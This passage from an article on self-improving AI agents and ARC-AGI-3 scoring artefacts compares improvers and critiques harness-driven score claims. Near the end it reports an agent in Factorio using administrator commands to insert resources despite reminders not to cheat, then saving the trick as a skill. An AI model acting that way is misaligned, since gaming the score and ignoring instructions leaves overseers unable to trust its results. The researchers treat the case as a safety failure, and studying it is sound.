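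SPIRAL's training signal gives the model much less guidance than AlphaZero receives. In *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel points out that tree search suggests a better action at every move, while simple reinforcement learning has to identify which parts of a long text led to success. In SPIRAL, a model that reasons well for four moves and blunders on the fifth gets the same negative signal for all five.

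Liu and colleagues had to add a correction to make training stable. In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so a win from that side is less impressive. They keep a running average b of the results for each game and role, and train on the difference

A = R − b

where R is the result of the current game. If the first player has averaged +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. People found the fault and repaired the improver.

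The main runs lasted 400 training steps. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in general reasoning, none of which involve the games. In the control condition, the same models learned to imitate winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, from which the team collected 25,000 such games.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
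| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for every model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 5.7 points of the 10.5-point gain, so just over half of it was available without self-play. Training on Kuhn poker alone gave a score of 43.4, so the other two games added only about one point.

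The gain depends heavily on the starting model. The three "Base" models, which had not had the usual training in following instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from drawing out abilities that ordinary training also draws out.

The game results also support this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player choosing moves at random (24.5%), probably because it often failed to produce a valid move. Its average win rate over six games was 18.7%, and self-play on all three training games raised this to 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model reached 57.6% without any of this training. Self-play therefore took the model only slightly beyond what conventional training achieves, though it needed no human-written problems.

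Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Training against random moves made the model collapse. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the win rate from 0% to 62.5% by step 384 but improved reasoning less than self-play did. The team conclude that the model learned to exploit that opponent. The smaller gain in reasoning is better evidence for this than the rising win rate, which ordinary learning would also produce.

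The self-playing model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent stayed challenging. These win rates would also fit a model that had almost stopped improving or was cycling through the same strategies, so tests outside self-play are essential. Liu and colleagues also report that gains levelled off with longer training.

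SPIRAL comes closer to Good's condition than AlphaZero does because some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. A model that reasons better might also write better training tasks or find faults in a training procedure. The experiment did not test this, and at step 400 the models were still training under the procedure that people had set up before step 1.

### Alpha Kombat

Cat Game Research's *Alpha Kombat* (2026), a page dated 25 October, calls its agent's loop recursive self-improvement. The agent is a recurrent network, like the one in RL², with about 50 million parameters. It plays both fighters in the Super Nintendo version of *Mortal Kombat* and chooses among ten actions, such as moving toward or away from the opponent.

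Several copies of the game record what each fighter did and how much damage followed. Once the shared pool has grown by 2,500 records and at least two minutes have passed, a program selects the training data. It keeps actions that coincided with a hit and gives them full weight. It also keeps a quarter of the actions that the opponent punished, but gives them a weight of 0.05. It discards cases where a fighter stood idle while damage occurred. The system then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and merges it into the main network. The players switch to the new weights when the next round begins, and recording continues throughout.

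This is a genuine self-play loop and, if it runs as described, it stores what it learns in the weights. The page opens with six figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 50 million parameters | The size of the network |
| 10 actions | The choices available on each turn |
| 3 promoted cycles | How often new weights replaced old ones |
| 29,400 records | The amount of stored play |
| Latest training loss of 0.72 | How well the network fits the selected records |
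| 3 active players | How much of the system was running |

None of these figures measures how well the agent fights. The loss comes closest, but it measures how well the network predicts the actions that the selection rule kept, so it can fall even when those actions are poor. Losses from different cycles also can't be compared directly, because the pool changes between them.

Cat Game Research write that every cycle produces a "strictly newer policy". That is true by construction, but a newer policy may be stronger, weaker or equal. The six steps on the page do not include a match between the new and old weights, so the system would promote a weaker policy as readily as a stronger one. As a safeguard against complete collapse, the system issues a warning when the fighters make contact in fewer than 1% of cases, but fighters can hit each other often and still play badly.

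Cycles are a particular risk here because both fighters use the same weights and the selection rule rewards whatever lands a hit. If the network never blocks low kicks, low kicks will land and fill the training data. A later version may learn to block them but become vulnerable to jumps. Each version could beat the one before without getting better against a person or the game's built-in opponents.

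The developers could test whether newer policies are stronger by saving the weights from before the first cycle and playing them against the latest version for 400 rounds, with exploration switched off and the sides swapped halfway. A 55% win rate for the newer policy would be two standard errors above an even score. They would also need opponents from outside the loop. *FightLadder* (2024), a research platform for fighting games, includes the Sega Genesis version of *Mortal Kombat*, so other teams could train independent opponents for a closely related game.

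Even a clear win would not show that the improver had changed. The trigger, the selection rule, the weights of 1.0 and 0.05, and the training method are fixed in advance. Random exploration falls from 15% of actions to 10% and then 5% as the network commits to its choices more often, but the thresholds for these reductions are fixed too. The page also describes several failures, such as frozen emulators and stalled players. The developers made the loop more reliable by adding monitoring that now detects them.

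Cat Game Research uses the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean a closed loop in which the network generates its own training data, and explicitly does not claim a leap beyond human intelligence. AlphaZero would also qualify under this loose definition.

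## Changing the procedure that produces improvements

AlphaZero, SIMA 2 and Alpha Kombat learn under an improver that people fixed in advance. A few research systems let the improver change, or test whether a changed one works better. Their agents write code, grade mathematics or edit neural network weights rather than learn during play. These experiments are a standard of comparison for game agents because they show what evidence of a better improver looks like and how hard it is to obtain.

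### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for proofs about its own code. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that

expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it

where utility is whatever the program has to maximise, such as its future score in a game. The rewrite may even replace the proof search, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, so no part of the improver is off limits. A harmful rewrite can get through only if the program's starting assumptions about itself or the world are wrong.

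The Gödel machine's requirement of proof is too strict for real agents. Suppose a game-playing agent could write notes after every room instead of after every defeat. To adopt this change, a Gödel machine would need a mathematical proof that the extra notes raise its expected score. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a network with billions of weights and a game whose rules are partly unknown.

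The Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced, replaces the proof with experiments. It starts from one coding agent, a frozen language model with tools for changing software, and repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A fixed prompt has a language model examine one of the parent's logged attempts at a task and write a plan for one improvement.
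3. The parent edits its own code to carry out the plan.
4. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks. It adds the child to the archive if the child's code runs and the child can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This allows a change that does not help at first to become the basis for a later one that does. The rule for picking parents also gives weaker agents a chance. In a successor system with a similar rule, an agent's weight in the draw is

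w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children it already has. If m is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.7 and has four children gets a weight of 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.15. An agent that scores only 0.5 but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost twice as likely to pick it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can become a better improver because the agent that solves programming tasks also edits its own code. Good's assumption therefore roughly holds within programming, though not in most games. But the procedure that decides what to improve stays as its designers wrote it, even if the agent gets better at carrying out plans.

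### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. The first meta agent is very simple. It receives the location of the code, earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The team call the full system DGM-Hyperagents because it keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

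| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out a change | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Rule for picking parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

The team tested the system in three areas, with five runs in each. In programming, the median success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 0.142 to 0.307 on the same benchmark, so the editable procedure had no clear advantage in programming.

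In the other two areas, the agent had to predict whether a conference accepted a research paper and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, respectively. In the robot area, the agent practised on reward functions for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that got the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores after 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

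| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Initial meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive, each child replaces its parent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each area | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

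The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review makes the improvement look larger than it is. The team report that the initial agent scored zero because it did not format its answers as required. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing hand-built reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better reference point.

The robot result is less open to this objection, although some of the initial agent's reward functions also failed to run. The final agents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the version that people had adapted often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Since the agents had practised only on walking, they must have learned something about designing rewards in general.

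The third and fourth rows each show results with one part of the system removed. Performance fell sharply both without a changing meta agent and without an archive, which is good evidence that both contribute. However, the fixed meta agent in the third row was the deliberately simple one. The full system's lead over the procedure that people had adapted to each area was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore show that the system can replace a crude improver with one about as good as people design, but not that it can surpass human design.

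### The improver comparison

These scores still measure how well the final agents do their tasks. To measure the improver, researchers have to give the original and the changed version the same job. Let A be a starting agent, T a set of practice tasks and B a budget. Let R(I, A, T, B) be the agent that improver I produces from A under those conditions, and let J be the average score on tests that neither improver has seen. The gain from an improver is

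G(I) = J(R(I, A, T, B)) − J(A)

and the improver comparison between the original I₀ and the changed I₁ is

D = G(I₁) − G(I₀)

Suppose the starting agent scores 20 points on a set of new games. After 50 rounds, the original improver's agent scores 35 and the changed improver's agent scores 47. The gains are 15 and 27, so D is 12. If repeated runs vary by only two or three points, the changed improver is better at this job.

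Both improvers have to start with the same agent because some agents are easier to improve than others. A mediocre improver may add 30 points to the score of an agent with one glaring fault, while an excellent improver adds almost nothing to an agent near the maximum score. Both also need the same budget because almost any improver does better with more attempts. Finally, both should stay frozen during the test. Otherwise the result mixes their ability to improve the task agent with their ability to improve themselves.

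An agent's own task score cannot replace this comparison. An agent that memorised a game's map may double its score without getting any better at teaching a beginner. Conversely, keeping better records of its experiments may not raise an agent's score today but may help in every later round.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by clade-level metaproductivity, which depends on how well an agent's descendants perform. This is a better indicator of an agent's ability to produce improvements than its own score. But descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a strong agent can have strong descendants even if it is a mediocre improver. The measure therefore does not replace a test from a common starting point.

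### Hyperagents in an unfamiliar area

Zhang's team ran almost exactly this experiment. They moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each meta agent stayed frozen and had 50 rounds to produce better graders. They call the resulting gain in test score "improvement@50", which corresponds to G with a budget of 50 rounds. They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately.

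| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The first and third rows form an improver comparison because they differ only in the meta agent, with the same starting agent, tasks and number of rounds. D is about 0.62, and the intervals are far apart. This is strong evidence that the changed meta agent was better at improving task agents, and that its skill carried over to an area where it had not practised.

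The task scores alone could not have established this, as the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine shows. Its agents did nearly as well on paper review and robot rewards, but their median gain was 0.0 when the team transferred them to mathematics grading. Part of the difference may come from its fixed planning step, which stayed in place during the transfer test.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools the hyperagents had built, especially a record of scores across versions and a memory of what earlier changes had done. According to one memory entry, one version had reviewed papers too harshly, and a later correction had gone too far, so that the corrected version accepted 94% of them. The next entry was a plan for a compromise with explicit thresholds. Unlike "yellow tiles open doors", which is about how to play one game, these notes are about how to improve an agent.

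Some of the 0.62 may reflect skill at fixing output formats. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to repair this in 50 rounds. A hyperagent that had already solved a similar problem in paper review therefore had a large advantage. A comparison would be more informative if the starting agent already produced valid grades. One run did start from an existing grader and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, but the matching control would be a run with the initial meta agent from the same starting point.

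The comparison also matched budgets only by number of rounds. A meta agent that makes more model calls per round uses more computation, so the result does not show that the changed improver is better for the same amount of computation.

The advantage was much smaller over a longer period. When both kinds of hyperagent continued modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents had a head start, but there is no firm evidence that they reached a higher level or that their gains compound.

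### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise its score on a task, such as training a model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system accepts a rewrite only if the new research agent earns a higher average grade on data that it could not see while working.

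In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final research agent, AIDE₈₅, also matched or beat AIDE-human on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to select rewrites. Two more complete runs accepted fewer rewrites, two and four, but they show that the first run was not a single lucky success.

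These gains are more convincing than a rise in score that might come from extra computation, because the dollar budget was fixed. One accepted change replaced a search that always built on the best solution so far with one that divides its attempts among five strategies. Other changes shortened the prompts, which had grown with every attempt, so that the same money paid for more attempts.

One change in AIDE₈₅, a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that got one lucky high score, never altered a choice when the team replayed the outside tests. Another change repaired a scoring program that had failed every test case in one task whenever a single case failed. That repair could raise the grade without making the agent a better researcher. The outside benchmarks avoid this problem because they were not used to choose the rewrites.

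Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But AIDE-human ran the outer loop for all eight days, so the research agent improved while its improver stayed the same, much as the robot programs of Bai and colleagues did. Unlike those programs, the research agent can take over the outer loop.

The team tested this in what they call the ignition test. They used AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first 50 steps, as the starting research agent for six new runs of 50 steps each. AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop in three of them, and AIDE-human ran it in the other three.

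| Agent in the outer loop | Runs | Average final grade |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₄₇ | 3 | 0.780 |
| AIDE-human | 3 | 0.782 |

This is an improver comparison with D = −0.002. AIDE₄₇ reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, so it may have been faster. The team rightly call the result inconclusive, because each had three runs and the runs differed widely. Both averages ended close to the original run's 0.778. If the tasks leave little room above that level, even a much better improver could not score much higher.

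The direct test did not support the conclusion that AIDE₄₇ was a better improver than AIDE-human. A developer who relied on task scores might have concluded that it was, because it had beaten AIDE-human on at least two of the four outside benchmarks. More runs could settle the question, but Srikanth and colleagues say they would be prohibitively expensive, since each step of the outer loop requires a research agent to work through a whole set of tasks.

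### A language model that edits its own weights

Hyperagents and AIDE² change the code around a model but leave its weights fixed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, improved itself by editing those weights directly, without training.

In each session, the model receives its graded answers to math practice problems. It writes code that reads or replaces its weights, and it can run the network up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocks gradients, which ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

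One early edit shows how this works. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the model ran out of space on 80.5% of the practice problems, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared the internal states of the network during 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the average direction u in which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of weights in layer 8:

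W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW is the part of the matrix whose output lies along u. After this edit, accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

The team then added a safeguard in which the software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions under this rule, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space.

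In a careful comparison, the original and edited models answered the same problems with the same random seeds, and the team chose the statistical test in advance. The gain of 6.6 points is very unlikely to be chance. The edit probably helped the model finish its answers more than it taught the model new mathematics, so the gain might be smaller with a higher token limit.

Fan and colleagues describe the eight sessions as a steady rise, with "each edit improving on the last". This misleadingly suggests that the gains accumulated. Every session started from the original weights, so the eighth edit did not build on the second, which had gained 4.0 points. The rising line shows which version the team would be using after each session. If three unrelated edits all help, they will come in ascending order of gain one time in six by chance.

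The improver also stayed the same, since the original model did the editing in all eight sessions. The team lists further rounds by an edited model as future work. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of self-modification, but not of recursive self-improvement. To compare improvers, the team could have the original model and the 63.8% model each edit the same third model, with the same number of runs.

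It is uncertain how widely this ability extends. Smaller versions of the same model made no edit, withdrew their edits or broke themselves. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability emerges with size, but they analysed only one such session for each smaller model. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models edit a target network to change its answers, found the skill mainly in two recent OpenAI models and almost no evidence of it in open models. Its tasks are different, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other, but the difference between them is a reason to repeat the 27B experiment independently.

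Earlier the same month, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had shown that a strong model can edit a weaker one. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, summarises their experiments. Takehi's team gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the fault to one direction in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

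| | Fan and colleagues | MIT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model that edits | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-6 Astra |
| Model that changes | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Accuracy before and after | 57.2% to 63.8% | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Could the edit change the editor? | Yes, if the edited model ran a later session | No |

The MIT experiment produced the larger gain but is further from recursive self-improvement, because nothing in the small model feeds back into Astra. The gain also depends on the test conditions. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) found that Astra's edit rarely ended the repetition when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The MIT team itself cautioned that such edits uncover skills instead of adding them (*Don't Train It, Write It*, 2026).

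Several of the MIT experiments involved games. In one, Astra edited 3.5% of the weights of a network whose simulated car kept stalling on a ramp, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes another, in which Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network for a version of Breakout in a single reply. That network scored 517, while one with the same structure scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Astra did not play the game or run the network while writing it. The difference in score therefore came from an outside model's knowledge of Breakout, and the network that played had no part in its own improvement.

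## How replays, harness changes and selected runs raise scores

Scores can also rise because of how developers run or report a test, without the agent getting better at playing or learning. Such a rise is an evaluation artefact. ARC-AGI-3 offers several examples. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on its semi-private games, and by the end of July a developer had reported 100% on its public games. Models did improve over those months, but the reports also differ in which games the agent played, what it knew beforehand, which harness it used and which runs counted.

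### Public and semi-private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play and study. ARC Prize keeps another 55 semi-private and uses them to test models that run on AI companies' own servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics.

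The same agent can get quite different scores on different sets of games. In ARC Prize's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, according to published figures from OpenAI and ARC Prize.

Developers can also tailor a harness to games they have seen. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers worked with, so the example shows uneven transfer more than a complete failure to transfer.

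For this reason, ARC Prize lists public scores only on its community leaderboard and keeps them off the official one.

### Playing again with notes

Agno, which makes software for building agents, let several models play the public games with notes from earlier play. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes three kinds of run. In a cold run, the agent starts each game knowing nothing about it. In a warm run, it has notes from its own earlier runs, and in a seeded run, it has notes that another model wrote. Warm and seeded runs are both warm starts, because the agent begins the test with notes from earlier play.

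| Model | Cold run | With GPT-5.6's notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.33 | 96.42 | 59.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.40 | 89.31 | 51.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.92 | 83.46, run not finished | 75.5 so far |

GPT-5.6 wrote a separate manual for each game, and the other models then played those same games. The manuals include facts about particular levels as well as general rules. One published sample consists mostly of rules, such as that clicking a red block reverses the direction in which the player's figure falls and uses up the block, and that a striped block kills only on its striped side. But the sample also corrects an earlier note about one column on level 6. In another game, GPT-5.6 had covered a diagonal in 18 clicks, and Gemini covered it in 7 after reading GPT-5.6's description.

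Bedi argues that the manuals don't contain stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on level 6 of lf52, the game with the most notes. This shows only that the lf52 notes did not get Gemini past that level. The notes on another game could still describe most of the route.

The larger problem is the comparison with people. Bedi reports that Gemini beat "the human baseline of 95.4". *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested 458 people and took its baselines from their first exposure to a game, so the human action counts include the actions people spent learning the rules.

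Suppose a person needs 30 actions on a level, 18 to work out the rules and 12 to carry out a plan. An agent that explores poorly takes 48 actions to work out the rules and then the same 12, so it uses 60. Because the benchmark squares the ratio of human to agent actions, the agent scores 25%. If it reads the rules in a manual, it needs only 12 actions and receives the maximum level score of 115%. Its ability to explore has not changed, and a person who had read the manual might also need only 12 actions.

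The 95.4 figure isn't an average person's score either, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on these games. It is close to the 95.3% that ARC Prize lists for its "Human Intelligence Harness". This is apparently the program that ARC Prize released to show that replaying recorded human play can solve every public game without any learning by the program.

ARC Prize's official scorecards do not show how an agent arrived at its moves. Agno records every action and, after a campaign ends, replays them through ARC Prize's server to obtain the scorecard. The scorecard confirms that the actions complete the levels, but not that the agent was seeing the levels for the first time. Developers can also generate scorecards themselves, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains, so an official scorecard does not mean that ARC Prize ran or checked the agent.

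Bedi discloses the warm starts and the use of public games. The experiment is good evidence that one model can use another's notes to play the same games much better. Gemini's two seeded runs scored 88.78 and 96.42, both more than 50 points above its cold run. But Gemini's gain is not self-improvement, because the notes came from another model.

GPT-5.6 did use its own notes, which makes its warm runs more relevant. It scored 96.15 in its cold run and 100, 94.81 and 100 in three warm runs. The average warm score is only about 2 points higher, and one warm run scored lower than the cold run. The action counts show a clearer difference. The cold run took 9,422 actions to complete 180 levels, while the third warm run completed all 183 in 7,189. The agent probably needed fewer actions because it had less to find out, which is cross-episode learning on games it had already played.

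### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and summarises long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

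Suppose Astra rules out two possible goals of a game while choosing its twelfth action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning available for the thirteenth action, while the Standard harness keeps only the parts Astra wrote down.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
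|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter are the best for each harness, but the first was at max effort and the second at high. When effort was equal, the Provider Adapter scored 35.9 points higher at max and 45.1 points higher at high.

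More computation does not explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level in the table. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with reasoning effort set to none. In the Standard harness, more effort raised the score steadily and lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions.

The best argument for the Standard harness is that every model gets the same minimal software, so differences in scores are easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize also argues that a generally intelligent system should not need help that people designed for a particular task. This argument is convincing against a harness full of hints about puzzle games, but less so against the Provider Adapter, whose features OpenAI offers to all developers for any task.

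OpenAI argues for retaining reasoning and summaries because it trains and deploys its models with both. Removing them tests the model under conditions its users would rarely meet. Human testers can also remember why they rejected an idea a minute ago without having to write it down. But companies manage their models' reasoning in different ways, so scores from provider-specific harnesses compare whole products rather than models alone.

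The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score is a better estimate of what a customer can get from Astra. Switching harnesses is not evidence that Astra improved itself, because people made the switch and the weights stayed the same.

Mixing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress over time. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is still a large improvement in less than two months.

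ARC Prize's *Results* can mislead in the same way, because its table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The GPT-6 score can only come from the Provider Adapter, so the rise across these scores reflects a change of harness as well as model.

### Three jumps from about 30%

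In the second half of 2026, three teams reported that their harnesses had raised ARC-AGI-3 scores from about 30% to between 95% and 100%. Two of them started from the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored in a test that ARC Prize ran and verified. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the organization tested the model only at high effort because time was short.

| | AVO | Strands | Prime Agent |
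|---|---|---|---|
| Lower figure | 30.16%, semi-private games | 30.16%, semi-private games | About 30%, game set unclear |
| Higher figure | 100%, public games | 99.95%, public games | 95.5%, public games |
| Check on the higher figure | Official scorecard for NVIDIA's own run | No outside verifier named | No outside verifier named |
| Earlier work on ARC-AGI-3 that people drew on | VISTA | PRO-LONG | PRO-LONG |

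NVIDIA (2026) built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up programs for graphics chips. It has a persistent memory, and a supervisor program redirects the main agent when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA's engineers gave AVO a new interface, partly modelled on an existing harness called VISTA. AVO, using Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions.

NVIDIA presents this in its headline as a rise from 30% to 100%, but states in the text that the 30% came from a different evaluation setup and reasoning setting, so the difference does not measure what AVO contributed. VISTA had also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, in 7,542 actions. AVO used 12% fewer actions than VISTA on the same games with the same model. This comparison is more informative, although NVIDIA cautions that many details differ here too.

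The Strands harness writes each board to a text file and adds it to a log. When it needs more moves, it starts a new agent that searches the log, runs scripts and writes the next list of actions. Over 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* credits the harness with raising the score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but doesn't mention that the two scores come from different games.

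*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that combines the notes and skills of Continual Harness with a persistent Python workspace and helper agents. The abstract of the 24 August version reports a rise "from 30% to 95.5%". The team had planned a direct comparison, but their own runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex scored below the companies' published results, so they used published figures. They acknowledge that these figures "situate the result rather than isolate a causal harness effect". The paper describes the figures both as official ARC results and as results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for the public games, so the origin of the 30% is uncertain.

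People changed the harness between the lower and higher scores in all three cases. None of the three reports gives the number of versions tried on the public games before the published run. The designs had also been tried on those games before. For example, a log-searching agent by the four people behind PRO-LONG has been on the community leaderboard since March, with a public score of 50.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores give a better estimate of a harness's effect, because the model was tested on the public games in several harnesses. It scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% in OpenAI's and 96.15% in Agno's cold run. The set of games was the same, though effort levels may have differed and Agno's developers could study the games beforehand. NVIDIA is therefore right that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, even though NVIDIA's own before-and-after figures are poor evidence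 for it.

To judge a claim of self-improvement, readers need to know whether the gain comes from what the agent stored or from what people built. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this for Prime Agent with the model Kimi K3.1 Pro by running the harness twice over a long series of ARC-AGI-3 levels, once with its memory intact and once with it wiped.

| Setup | Share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with nothing kept | 25.8% |
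| Prime Agent, memory wiped | 65.8% |
| Prime Agent, memory kept | 65.8% |

The harness added 40 points, but its stored memory did not increase the share of levels solved or measurably reduce effort on those levels. On separate games that the agent had not played before, there was a small saving in effort, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This evidence comes from one model, and another might use its memory better. Prime Agent is subtitled "A Self-Improving RLM Harness", but in this test the whole gain came from how people had set up the agent to play.

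An agent can also store something that raises its score without improving its play. During a run in Factorio, a game about building factories, Prime Agent discovered administrator commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, then saved the trick as a skill. This met a simple definition of self-improvement, since the agent changed itself, the change lasted and the measured result went up. Karten and colleagues treat it as a safety failure and recommend limiting the commands available to the agent and checking the game's state independently.

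### Keeping the best result

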